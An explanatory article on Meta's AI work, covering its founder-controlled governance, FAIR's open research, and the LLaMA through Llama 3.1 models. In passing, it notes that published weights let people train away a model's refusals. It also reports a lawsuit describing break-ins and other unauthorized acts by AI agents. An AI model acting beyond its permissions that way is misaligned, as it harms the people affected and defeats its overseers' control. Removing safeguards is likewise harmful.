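# Meta's AI organization: open research, the Llama models and the superintelligence lab

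## Meta and its founder's control of the company

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook in 2004, renamed it in 2021, and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. The apps are free and funded by advertising. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends its shareholders before their annual meeting, 2025 revenue was $200.97 billion and operating profit was $83.28 billion. On an average day in December 2025, 3.58 billion people used at least one of the apps. Revenue grew faster in the first quarter of 2026, when Meta (2026) reported $56.3 billion, a third more than a year earlier.

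Meta can fund its AI research from advertising revenue without selling access to its models, and it can offer a new model to the billions of people who already use its apps.

Meta's AI work has moved between organizations. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a lab that published its findings openly, began in 2013 and was later renamed Fundamental AI Research. In 2023 Meta formed a product group called GenAI, which built the Meta AI assistant and Llama 2 through Llama 4. Since mid-2025 all of Meta's AI work has been part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Zuckerberg says his aim is "personal superintelligence", meaning that each person would have such AI to serve their own goals.

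### Models, weights and openness

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Repeatedly picking a likely piece, appending it and running the program again produces an essay, a block of code or a command to other software. The model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Training starts from random values, has the model predict the next piece of an enormous body of text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct piece more likely. Further training on sample conversations and on ratings of the model's answers turns the text predictor into an assistant.

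Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and train it further, for instance to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and can withdraw it, but it permanently loses both abilities if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition, reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose, and that come with what people need to do so. For an AI model, that includes the code and a detailed account of the training data. Meta long called Llama open source, but by this definition it was open-weight. A frontier model is one about as capable as the best models at the time.

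### Thirteen percent of the shares, sixty-one percent of the votes

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten. On April 1, 2026 there were 2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B shares outstanding, which makes

$$2{,}196{,}045{,}588 + 10 \times 342{,}377{,}716 = 5{,}619{,}822{,}748 \text{ votes.}$$

Zuckerberg controls 341,823,978 of the Class B shares, or 99.8% of them, plus 639,347 Class A shares that belong to a research nonprofit and in which he has no financial interest. That gives him

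$$10 \times 341{,}823{,}978 + 639{,}347 = 3{,}418{,}879{,}127 \text{ votes,}$$

or 60.8% of the total. His Class B holding is 13.5% of all shares. If every other shareholder on earth voted for a proposal and Zuckerberg voted against it, the proposal would fail with 39.2%.

On the April 2026 figures, Zuckerberg could also sell nearly a third of his stake and keep control. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so he needs to keep only about 9.1% of the company to outvote everyone else. If the Class B shares fall below half the votes, Meta's charter automatically splits the board into three groups elected in different years, which Meta acknowledges may delay a change of control.

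### The board

Nasdaq treats a company as a "controlled company" when one holder has more than half the voting power for electing directors. It exempts such a company from having a mostly independent board, a compensation committee and an independent process for nominating directors. Meta qualifies for the exemptions but has chosen not to use them. Eleven of its twelve directors count as independent, and only independent directors sit on the committees.

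Independence in Nasdaq's sense means having no relationship that would interfere with a director's judgment. It does not mean that Zuckerberg lacks the votes to replace the director next May. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, is lead independent director and can call board meetings and set agenda items without the chairman's consent. The others are

- the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the technology investor Charles Songhurst
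- John Arnold, who made a fortune trading energy and now runs a philanthropy
- Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Andrew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash
- Peggy Alford, chief financial officer of eBay
- John Elkann, who heads the investment company Exor
- Nancy Killefer, formerly of McKinsey and the Treasury
- Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship

None of these directors is an AI researcher. Some have financial interests in the field. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, in which Andreessen's firm held a stake, and invested in funds run by the venture firm NFDG, including one in which Collison had an interest. The board reviewed these ties and judged them harmless.

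Kimmitt told shareholders in the same proxy statement that the board had overseen AI strategy during the year, covering hiring, frontier models, data centers and the deals to finance them. Two committees share the work. The audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which includes generative AI, cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. The risk and strategy committee advises on how to balance growth against risk. The board created both in June 2025, when it disbanded two older committees, and by the end of that year the risk and strategy committee had met twice. Directors may well discuss catastrophic risk, but the duties Meta lists for its committees do not mention it. Catastrophic risk means very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or humans losing control of AI.

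### What shareholders have asked for

Any shareholder who meets modest ownership requirements can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are worded as requests, so the board can decline to act on them even if they pass.

AI became a prominent subject of shareholder proposals at Meta in 2024. That year Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led a set of proposals at large technology companies out of concern that generative AI would spread false information in an election year, as Fortune (2024) reported. Its proposal at Meta asked for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare. In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit, sponsored a proposal for a yearly report on improper use of outside data in AI development. The proposal was almost identical to a 2025 request, which PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight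 at Meta* reproduces in full. Also in 2026, Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, asked for an assessment of Meta's use of people's chatbot conversations to choose the advertising they see, a practice that began in December 2025.

All of them failed. The table shows the AI proposals and, for comparison, the yearly proposal to give every share one vote. The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta's official notices of the results, *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). The 2026 counts are approximate, calculated from percentages in *Meta AGM Results* by the governance blogger corpgov.

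| Year | Proposal | Votes for (millions) | Share for | Share for, founder's votes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Report on generative AI and misinformation | 839 | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI in targeted advertising | 724 | 14.5% | 46.3% |
| 2025 | Report on AI data use | 494 | 9.9% | 31.9% |
| 2025 | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | 321 | 6.5% | 20.7% |
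| 2026 | Report on AI data use | about 505 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| 2026 | Assessment of data from AI chatbots | about 330 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| 2024 | One vote per share | 1,319 | 26.3% | 83.9% |
| 2025 | One vote per share | 1,287 | 25.8% | 82.5% |
| 2026 | One vote per share | about 1,310 | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The last column is an estimate, because Meta does not publish results by share class. It assumes that Zuckerberg voted every share with the board. For 2024 and 2025, it subtracts all Class B votes from the "against" total. The 2026 figure is corpgov's, which subtracts only Zuckerberg's votes. Some of the campaigners' figures are slightly higher. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* also gives 53.6% for the misinformation proposal, but its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%. NorthStar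 Asset Management, whose pension plan sponsored the 2026 one-vote proposal, put outside support in 2025 at 88%.

The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged fellow shareholders to support a proposal that Meta publish voting results for each share class, so that they would no longer have to be estimated. The board replied that its existing disclosures were enough. The proposal also failed, with 20.1% of all votes and an estimated 64.7% of outside shareholders' votes.

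Outside shareholders clearly want more power over Meta, but they have shown much less interest in using it on AI. Most of the table doesn't support the view that Zuckerberg is blocking outside investors who want caution on AI. Only one AI proposal, the 2024 proposal on misinformation, won most outside votes. With one vote per share and Zuckerberg still opposed, it would have lost with about 44%. Under the same rule, the 2025 proposal to give every share one vote would have passed with about 68%. Every AI proposal in the table asked for a report or an assessment, and none asked Meta to delay a model or change how it builds one.

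Outside shareholders have no more leverage in director elections. Elkann had missed more meetings than most of his colleagues, and corpgov estimates that he won only 44.6% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's in 2026, but he kept his seat.

### Courts, regulators and the Oversight Board

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, with any damages going to the company. Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed in November 2025 to settle one for $190 million. NorthStar, in the statement supporting its proposal, called this the second-largest settlement on record in a suit over directors' oversight. The shareholders had alleged that the board failed to supervise Zuckerberg and the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg while the company harvested users' data illegally. The case was about privacy, but shareholders could one day use the same legal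 theory in a suit over AI. Such a suit would come late, though, because it requires a loss to the company, which makes it far better suited to a fine already paid than to a danger to the public that has not yet come about.

The Oversight Board has less power than its name suggests. Meta created it, separately from the board of directors, to hear appeals over posts on its social networks, and funds it through a trust. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy. In February 2024 it let Meta leave up an altered video of President Biden but called the company's rules on manipulated media incoherent, and Meta soon announced wider labeling of AI-made images and video. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for changing its moderation policies "hastily", but could do little more. The Oversight Board's remit covers AI only as it relates to content, not whether Meta trains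 a more capable model or publishes its weights.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has legal power over Meta in a narrow area. An order that resulted from a 2019 privacy settlement, for which Meta also paid $5 billion, requires the company to run a privacy program under a qualified board committee and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. The order also sets independence requirements for directors on the committees that oversee privacy and nominations, so Meta could not drop those requirements simply by claiming Nasdaq's exemptions. The order applies to AI when a model or chatbot uses personal information, but it does not cover a model that could help someone build a weapon if no personal data is involved.

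Only one of the outside challenges aims at frontier development itself. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems (using AI to build better AI) and the development of superintelligence, which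 is the declared purpose of Meta's AI organization.

The lawsuit is potentially the strongest check, because an injunction would bind Meta however Zuckerberg voted, but it is unlikely to succeed. California requires private plaintiffs under this statute to show that they themselves lost money or property. The complaint also opens with break-ins and other unauthorized acts by AI agents that involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems rather than Meta's. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

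### For and against founder control

Meta's board defends the share structure as a way to plan for the long term, and cites "various studies", which it does not name, finding that companies with unequal voting rights perform no worse. Meta does make long-term investments, such as Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, which accounted for 18% of total costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. According to NorthStar, alarm over AI spending cut Meta's market value by $214 billion in October 2025. A chief executive whom investors could dismiss might have pulled back, but Zuckerberg did not have to. His control also lets Meta reorganize or commit money faster than a company whose leader must first win over large shareholders.

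NorthStar cites the same episode as evidence against the structure. Zuckerberg makes the decision but bears 13.5% of the loss, and the other owners cannot remove him if his judgment fails. The voting adviser Glass Lewis (2025) recommended one vote per share to protect common shareholders, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, wants unequal voting phased out within seven years.

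Both arguments are about investors' money, and neither settles whether founder control makes dangerous AI more likely. Ordinary shareholders might press for faster releases. A founder they cannot fire is unusually free to hold back a profitable model, or to release one when everyone else in the company objects, so much depends on how seriously Zuckerberg takes the danger.

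## Facebook AI Research and its open publishing, 2013–2022

Zuckerberg's first large commitment to AI was Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a lab with no product to ship. Facebook announced it on December 9, 2013, with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), as its director. LeCun wrote that the lab had the "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI, in an announcement that Drobnis (2013) reprinted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*.

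Earlier, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, LeCun had developed the convolutional network, which recognizes images by sliding the same small pattern detectors across every part of a picture. Convolutional networks are a form of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2013 Google was using deep learning to search people's photos, and The Conversation described Facebook's lab as Zuckerberg's response. Zuckerberg attended the conference where Facebook made the announcement, hosted a reception for leading researchers the night before, and spent the rest of his time there recruiting.

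Facebook also had a commercial reason. It wanted to use its huge store of data, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013). LeCun was frank about this in an interview with the reporter Ball for NYU soon afterward, saying that a program could learn by trial and error which stories to show in a person's news feed, with a click on "Like" as the reward. In the long run he imagined a "digital best friend" that would understand each user's aspirations and stand between them and the digital world. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" recognizably descends from that idea. LeCun thought machines as intelligent as humans were far away.

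Facebook had first called LeCun only for advice. He suggested other candidates to Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, and said that he was happy at NYU and would not leave New York. Zuckerberg then spoke to him by phone and later in person, and accepted both conditions. LeCun kept a part-time professorship, and Facebook put the lab's New York office just up the street from his department.

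LeCun said in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organize the lab, and he immediately made open research the center of his plans. The open publication policy therefore depended on his convictions and on Zuckerberg's consent, which Zuckerberg could withdraw at any time.

### How the lab worked

LeCun took Bell Labs as his model. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, a Google executive, he said a lab should hire the best people, give them the means to succeed, point them in a good direction and get out of their way. He argued that a lab that directs its scientists too closely gets only the results it expects.

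FAIR's researchers largely chose their own problems. They posted papers online, often months before peer review, and usually released the code so that others could rerun the experiments. Many kept university posts. Joelle Pineau, for example, led FAIR's Montreal lab from 2017 while remaining a professor at McGill University. LeCun persuaded the company to open a Paris lab in 2015 (Fortune, 2025). French doctoral students could work there while a university co-supervised them, and the lab later did much of the work on the first LLaMA model.

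A separate group, Applied Machine Learning, put AI into Facebook's products, including feed ranking, advertising and translation. The split protected researchers from product deadlines. It also meant that a good result at FAIR reached Facebook's users only if engineers elsewhere in the company adopted it.

### PyTorch

FAIR's most widely used creation is PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks. In symbols, each small shift that training makes to a weight $w$ is

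$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is a slope that measures how fast the model's error $L$ rises as $w$ rises. The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody can derive these slopes by hand for millions of weights, so researchers use software.

Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, originally required programmers to describe the whole calculation as a fixed diagram before running any of it. PyTorch, which FAIR released in early 2017, ran ordinary Python code line by line, recorded each operation as it happened, and worked backward through the record to compute the gradients used to train the network. A researcher could stop partway through to inspect a number, or write a network whose structure changed with each input. This was a large improvement for researchers who tried many ideas and discarded most of them.

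Facebook's own products ran on another library, Caffe2, which engineers had built for speed and reliability at scale. In 2018 the company began merging Caffe2 into PyTorch so that code from the lab could run in products without a rewrite. By then PyTorch was spreading through universities and rival companies, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020. In September 2022 Meta handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Amazon, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its board, and competitors could invest in PyTorch without fearing that Meta would use its control of the project against them.

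### Learning without labels, in speech and proteins

Most machine learning in 2013 needed people to label the data, for example by marking each photo "cat" or transcribing each recording. LeCun had long argued for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by filling in hidden parts of the data. He expected the method to succeed first with video, but he told Manyika he was surprised that its great success came in text, where the model only has to choose among a finite number of words. His later research on world models, systems that predict how their surroundings change, grew out of the difficulty of applying the method to video.

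FAIR also made the method work for speech. Its wav2vec 2.0 system, published in 2020, splits a recording into short slices and hides some of them. For each hidden slice, the model must pick the true sound from a set that includes decoys from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn how speech sounds follow one another, which it can do without transcripts. A brief second round of training on transcribed speech then connects sounds to letters. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, the system needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on a standard test of clearly read audiobooks and 8.2% on a harder set. That made speech recognition plausible for languages with little transcribed speech.

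Another FAIR team treated proteins as text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The team's ESM models learned to predict hidden letters in millions of natural sequences. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so a model that fills in the letters well has learned something about the protein's shape. In 2022 the team used its largest model, with 15 billion weights, as the basis for ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence alone. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was generally more accurate, but it was slower because it first had to search databases for related proteins. With ESMFold's speed, the team could predict more than 600 million structures, mostly for proteins from microbes that no one had studied, and it published them in a free atlas.

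Nothing about ESM obviously helped to sell advertising, and a lab that answered to product managers would probably not have built it.

### What Meta gained by giving research away

Meta lost no advertising sales when rivals used PyTorch. It benefited from sharing the library because outsiders improved it, chip makers tuned their hardware for it, and new employees had often learned it at university.

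Openness also helped with hiring. Scientists' careers depend on published work, and LeCun told Manyika that a company that forbids scientists to discuss their work will struggle to hire good ones. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ross Taylor's account independently supports him. Taylor co-founded Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with their code, which Facebook acquired in 2019. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said the founders joined Facebook because they liked the PyTorch developers and wanted to work more closely with them.

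LeCun also argued that publishing helps expose errors. In a closed lab, he said, an idea can look better at each level of the hierarchy because nobody outside can test it. Publication opens it to people who have no reason to hold back criticism. It also helps executives who cannot judge basic research themselves, since they can see whether a paper wins a prize or other scientists build on it.

His example of this benefit, an open-source package that a company's own product groups ignore while the rest of the industry uses it, also illustrates the main complaint about labs like FAIR. He named no company, but Facebook had struggled for years with this gap between research and products. In 2018 it put FAIR and the applied group under one executive, Jérôme Pesenti, and LeCun became chief AI scientist, a post he held until 2025, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. In June 2022 Meta broke up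 that central organization, moving the applied teams into the product groups they served and FAIR into Reality Labs, the headset division. Pesenti left. When he announced the change, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, conceded that the central organization had found it hard to integrate with products as deeply as Meta had hoped.

Openness also had a less visible drawback. LeCun credits shared code with the "incredible speed of progress" in AI. People who think the field is moving too fast for safety have reason to hold that speed against FAIR, because PyTorch helped every lab that adopted it, careful or not.

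### OPT-175B

OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had been the best-known large language model since 2020, but outsiders could not examine its weights and could only send it text over the internet and read the replies. In May 2022 Meta extended FAIR's open approach to these models by releasing one close to GPT-3 in size and ability. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued that the whole research community should define what counts as harm from such models, and that it could do this only if it had models to study.

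Meta published the training code and eight smaller models of up to 66 billion weights. It gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied, under a license that barred commercial use. Meta's staff checked each request by hand and favored applicants with publications and an institutional email address. By late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied and 668 had received access, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022).

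The most unusual part of the release was the logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training run going. Zhang and colleagues reported that over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the team cycled out more than 100 machines. When the model's error rose sharply instead of falling, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller steps. The team acknowledged that they also changed other settings mid-run, partly by guesswork.

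The published figures show how much time this cost. The run needed about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, on 992 chips that each managed up to $1.47 \times 10^{14}$ per second:

$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^{23}}{992 \times 1.47 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

The run lasted 63 days, from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Lockwood, who collected these figures, estimates that the machines did useful training 52% to 59% of the time. Companies rarely publish this kind of information, and it was valuable to anyone planning a similar run, including Meta's competitors.

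Zhang and colleagues were just as open about the model's faults. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and the team suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in the training data were the cause. Prompts that provoked such text were "trivial to find". The team chose not to apply the known remedies because it aimed to replicate GPT-3. It called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

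OPT is good evidence that a company can publish a model's weaknesses along with the model, but weaker evidence that controlled release works. Meta screened applicants for only one of the nine models, and the other eight were trained on the same data. Meta also could not recall the copies it had approved. GPT-3-class models were too limited for this to matter much in 2022, but the same procedure would give little protection for a model that could do serious damage.

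### Galactica

Six months later, a team of about eight people led by Taylor released Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022, *Galactica*) trained it on a small, selected collection that included 48 million papers, along with protein sequences and chemical formulas. They put special markers around each reference to teach the model to predict which paper a passage should cite. The largest version, with 120 billion weights, solved 20.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a model more than four times its size.

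Meta released the weights and, on November 15, 2022, opened a public website where anyone could type a request. Users soon got it to write fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it racist, and it also invented references. Michael Black, a computer scientist, warned in The Decoder's *Danger to science* of an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which real researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and other authors would copy the false references into their own work. The site's filter also drew complaints, and Vice reported that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Meta took the site down on November 17.

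One setting made the invented references worse. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. Near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring piece. At higher values, it picks less likely pieces more often, which makes prose livelier. Suppose there are two candidates, and the wrong one has a 30% chance at $T = 1$. The program picks it about once in 5,000 tries at $T = 0.1$, but nearly one time in four at $T = 0.7$. This variety is harmless in an essay's phrasing but ruins a citation. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the temperature to 0.7 for the website to improve the text, though this made the references worse.

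The setting is only part of the explanation. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor said the team was overstretched and had released a base model, which had not been further trained to act as an assistant, "without checks". The team relied on four warnings about false output and on users' good faith. It also wanted to see what scientists would ask, and thought a public site was the quickest way for eight people to catch up with OpenAI. Taylor told Lambert that language models were not a priority for Meta then. The freedom that produced PyTorch and ESM had also allowed such a small team to release an unfinished system to the public under Meta's name.

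LeCun blamed the critics and complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". Pineau, by then head of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had misjudged what people would expect, had published no guide to responsible use, and would manage such a release if it did it again. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's site closed. ChatGPT also made things up, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, which suggests that false output alone did not cause Galactica's failure. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and did not present it as an authority on science.

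Meta withdrew the Galactica website after an outcry over the output people saw there, but researchers could still download the weights. People often remember this as Meta withdrawing the model itself. If the danger was a flood of fake papers, closing the site made them harder for casual users to produce, but anyone with the hardware and patience to run the model could still generate them.

In February 2023 Meta made researchers fill out a form to get its next model, LLaMA. When someone asked why, LeCun cited the abuse the company had received over Galactica.

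## The Llama models and their licence, 2023–2024

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. By March 3, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By July 2024, Meta was letting almost anyone download a model close to the best in the world. It called the license open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected.

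### LLaMA, February 2023

LLaMA was a set of four models from FAIR with 7 to 65 billion weights (also called parameters). The largest was about a third the size of GPT-3, and the team had made the models small on purpose.

A year earlier, a group at DeepMind had worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. Their rule came to about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that the rule covers only the cost of training. A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and a bigger model costs more to run. If a model will have many users, it is cheaper overall to choose a small one and train it far beyond 20 tokens per weight. The team found that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens.

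Later releases took this much further, as the table shows.

| Release | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 |
| | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 |
| | 32.5 | 1.4 | 43 |
| | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 7 | 2.0 | 286 |
| | 13 | 2.0 | 154 |
| | 34 (withheld) | 2.0 | 59 |
| | 70 | 2.0 | 29 |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 8 | about 15 | about 1,900 |
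| | 70 | about 15 | about 210 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |

The largest model in each generation stayed fairly close to the DeepMind rule, but the small ones were trained on far more text than it recommended. People could run these small models on their own machines. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version ran on a single graphics chip and beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many weights.

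The 65-billion-weight model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. It matched the best published models on many tests but trailed DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM by a few points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the model had trained on too few books and academic papers. They had used 177 gigabytes of both combined, while competitors had used up to two terabytes of books. Some of LLaMA's books came from Books3, a collection of pirated copies that later drew lawsuits.

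Meta published the code under a standard free-software license but restricted the weights to research use, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta asked websites to remove the leaked copies but kept giving researchers access. LLaMA's small size, which had made it useful to researchers, also made the leaked copies useful to other people. By mid-March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. A Stanford group had also spent less than $600 training the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

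On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta had shared the weights so widely, and with so few safeguards, that it should have expected them to spread. They asked how the company had assessed the risks beforehand. As an example of misuse, they pointed out that LLaMA would write a note in which a scammer poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused to write one.

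The example was weak, since a swindler can write such a note without help. The complaint about process was stronger, because Meta's release depended on every recipient keeping the files private, and one careless or defiant recipient could leak them. But the letter could not compel Meta to do anything. Six weeks later, the company released a stronger model and stopped vetting recipients.

### Llama 2, July 2023

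Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, for commercial as well as research use. The new GenAI product group built it with several of LLaMA's developers. Each size came as a base model and a chat version. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the chat tuning in unusual detail, because competitors such as OpenAI kept theirs mostly secret.

The team first trained the base model on sample conversations. It had millions of examples from outside sources but got better results by setting them aside and paying people to write new ones. It stopped collecting these at 27,540, when the model's answers were often as good as the ones people were writing.

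Next, workers wrote prompts, read two answers to each and picked the better one. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons and used them to train reward models, which read an answer and give it a score. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the weights much more. The team also required a wider gap in scores where workers had marked one answer as much better.

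Helpfulness and safety can conflict, since the most helpful answer to a question about making a bomb is also dangerous. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each. Both models were reliable only in clear cases. The safety model agreed with the workers 94% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference.

The chat model then generated several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. The team repeated this with new comparisons, because a reward model becomes unreliable once the chat model's answers differ in style from those the reward model was trained on. The third version got worse at rhyming, so the team included the best answers from earlier rounds when training later versions. For the final version, the team added reinforcement learning, which adjusts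 the chat model's weights directly to raise the reward model's scores. Only the 70-billion-weight model generated answers for the selection step. The team trained the smaller models on its best answers, which is a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

On some tests, Llama 2 was roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but it was well behind GPT-4. Its largest base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. It was much weaker than GPT-3.5 at programming, solving 29.9% of a standard set of problems compared with 48.1%.

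Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had not had time for enough red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It still released the larger and more capable 70-billion-parameter model on schedule. The chat tuning made Llama 2 safer for businesses that used it as supplied, but anyone who wanted to avoid the tuning could use the untuned base models, which Meta published on the same day.

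### Llama 3 and 3.1, 2024

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes. Llama 3.1 followed on July 23 with improved versions of both and a new model with 405 billion parameters.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, credits Llama 3's gains mainly to better data and more computing, as the design had changed little since LLaMA. About half of the training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was in languages other than English. The team removed duplicate pages and lines that recurred across documents, such as cookie warnings. It also had Llama 2 judge whether web pages met the team's quality requirements, then trained small, fast classifiers on those judgments to filter the rest.

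To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models, each using at most about 1/3,800 of the final model's computing budget. Extrapolating from the results, the team calculated that the model should have 402 billion weights and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens.

These two numbers are enough to estimate how much computing the training took. For each token, a weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to correct it. The total is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

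$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

The EU's AI Act, which took effect nine days after Llama 3.1's release, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that, so it did not qualify for the Act's exemption for open models. The largest Llama 2 model used an estimated $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

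The run used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faulty chips alone interrupted it 148 times.

Meta kept the tuning simple. The team again trained the model on sample conversations and the model's own best answers, but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization. This method trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The team considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to apply at that size.

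The next table compares the 405-billion-weight model with closed models available in July 2024. The figures, published by Meta, are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
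| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama beat GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests Meta listed, but came first outright on only five. Meta chose the tests, so the exact count means little. Still, the results suggest that Llama was slightly behind the leaders, whereas Llama 2 had been a generation behind. Much stronger models have long since overtaken all four models.

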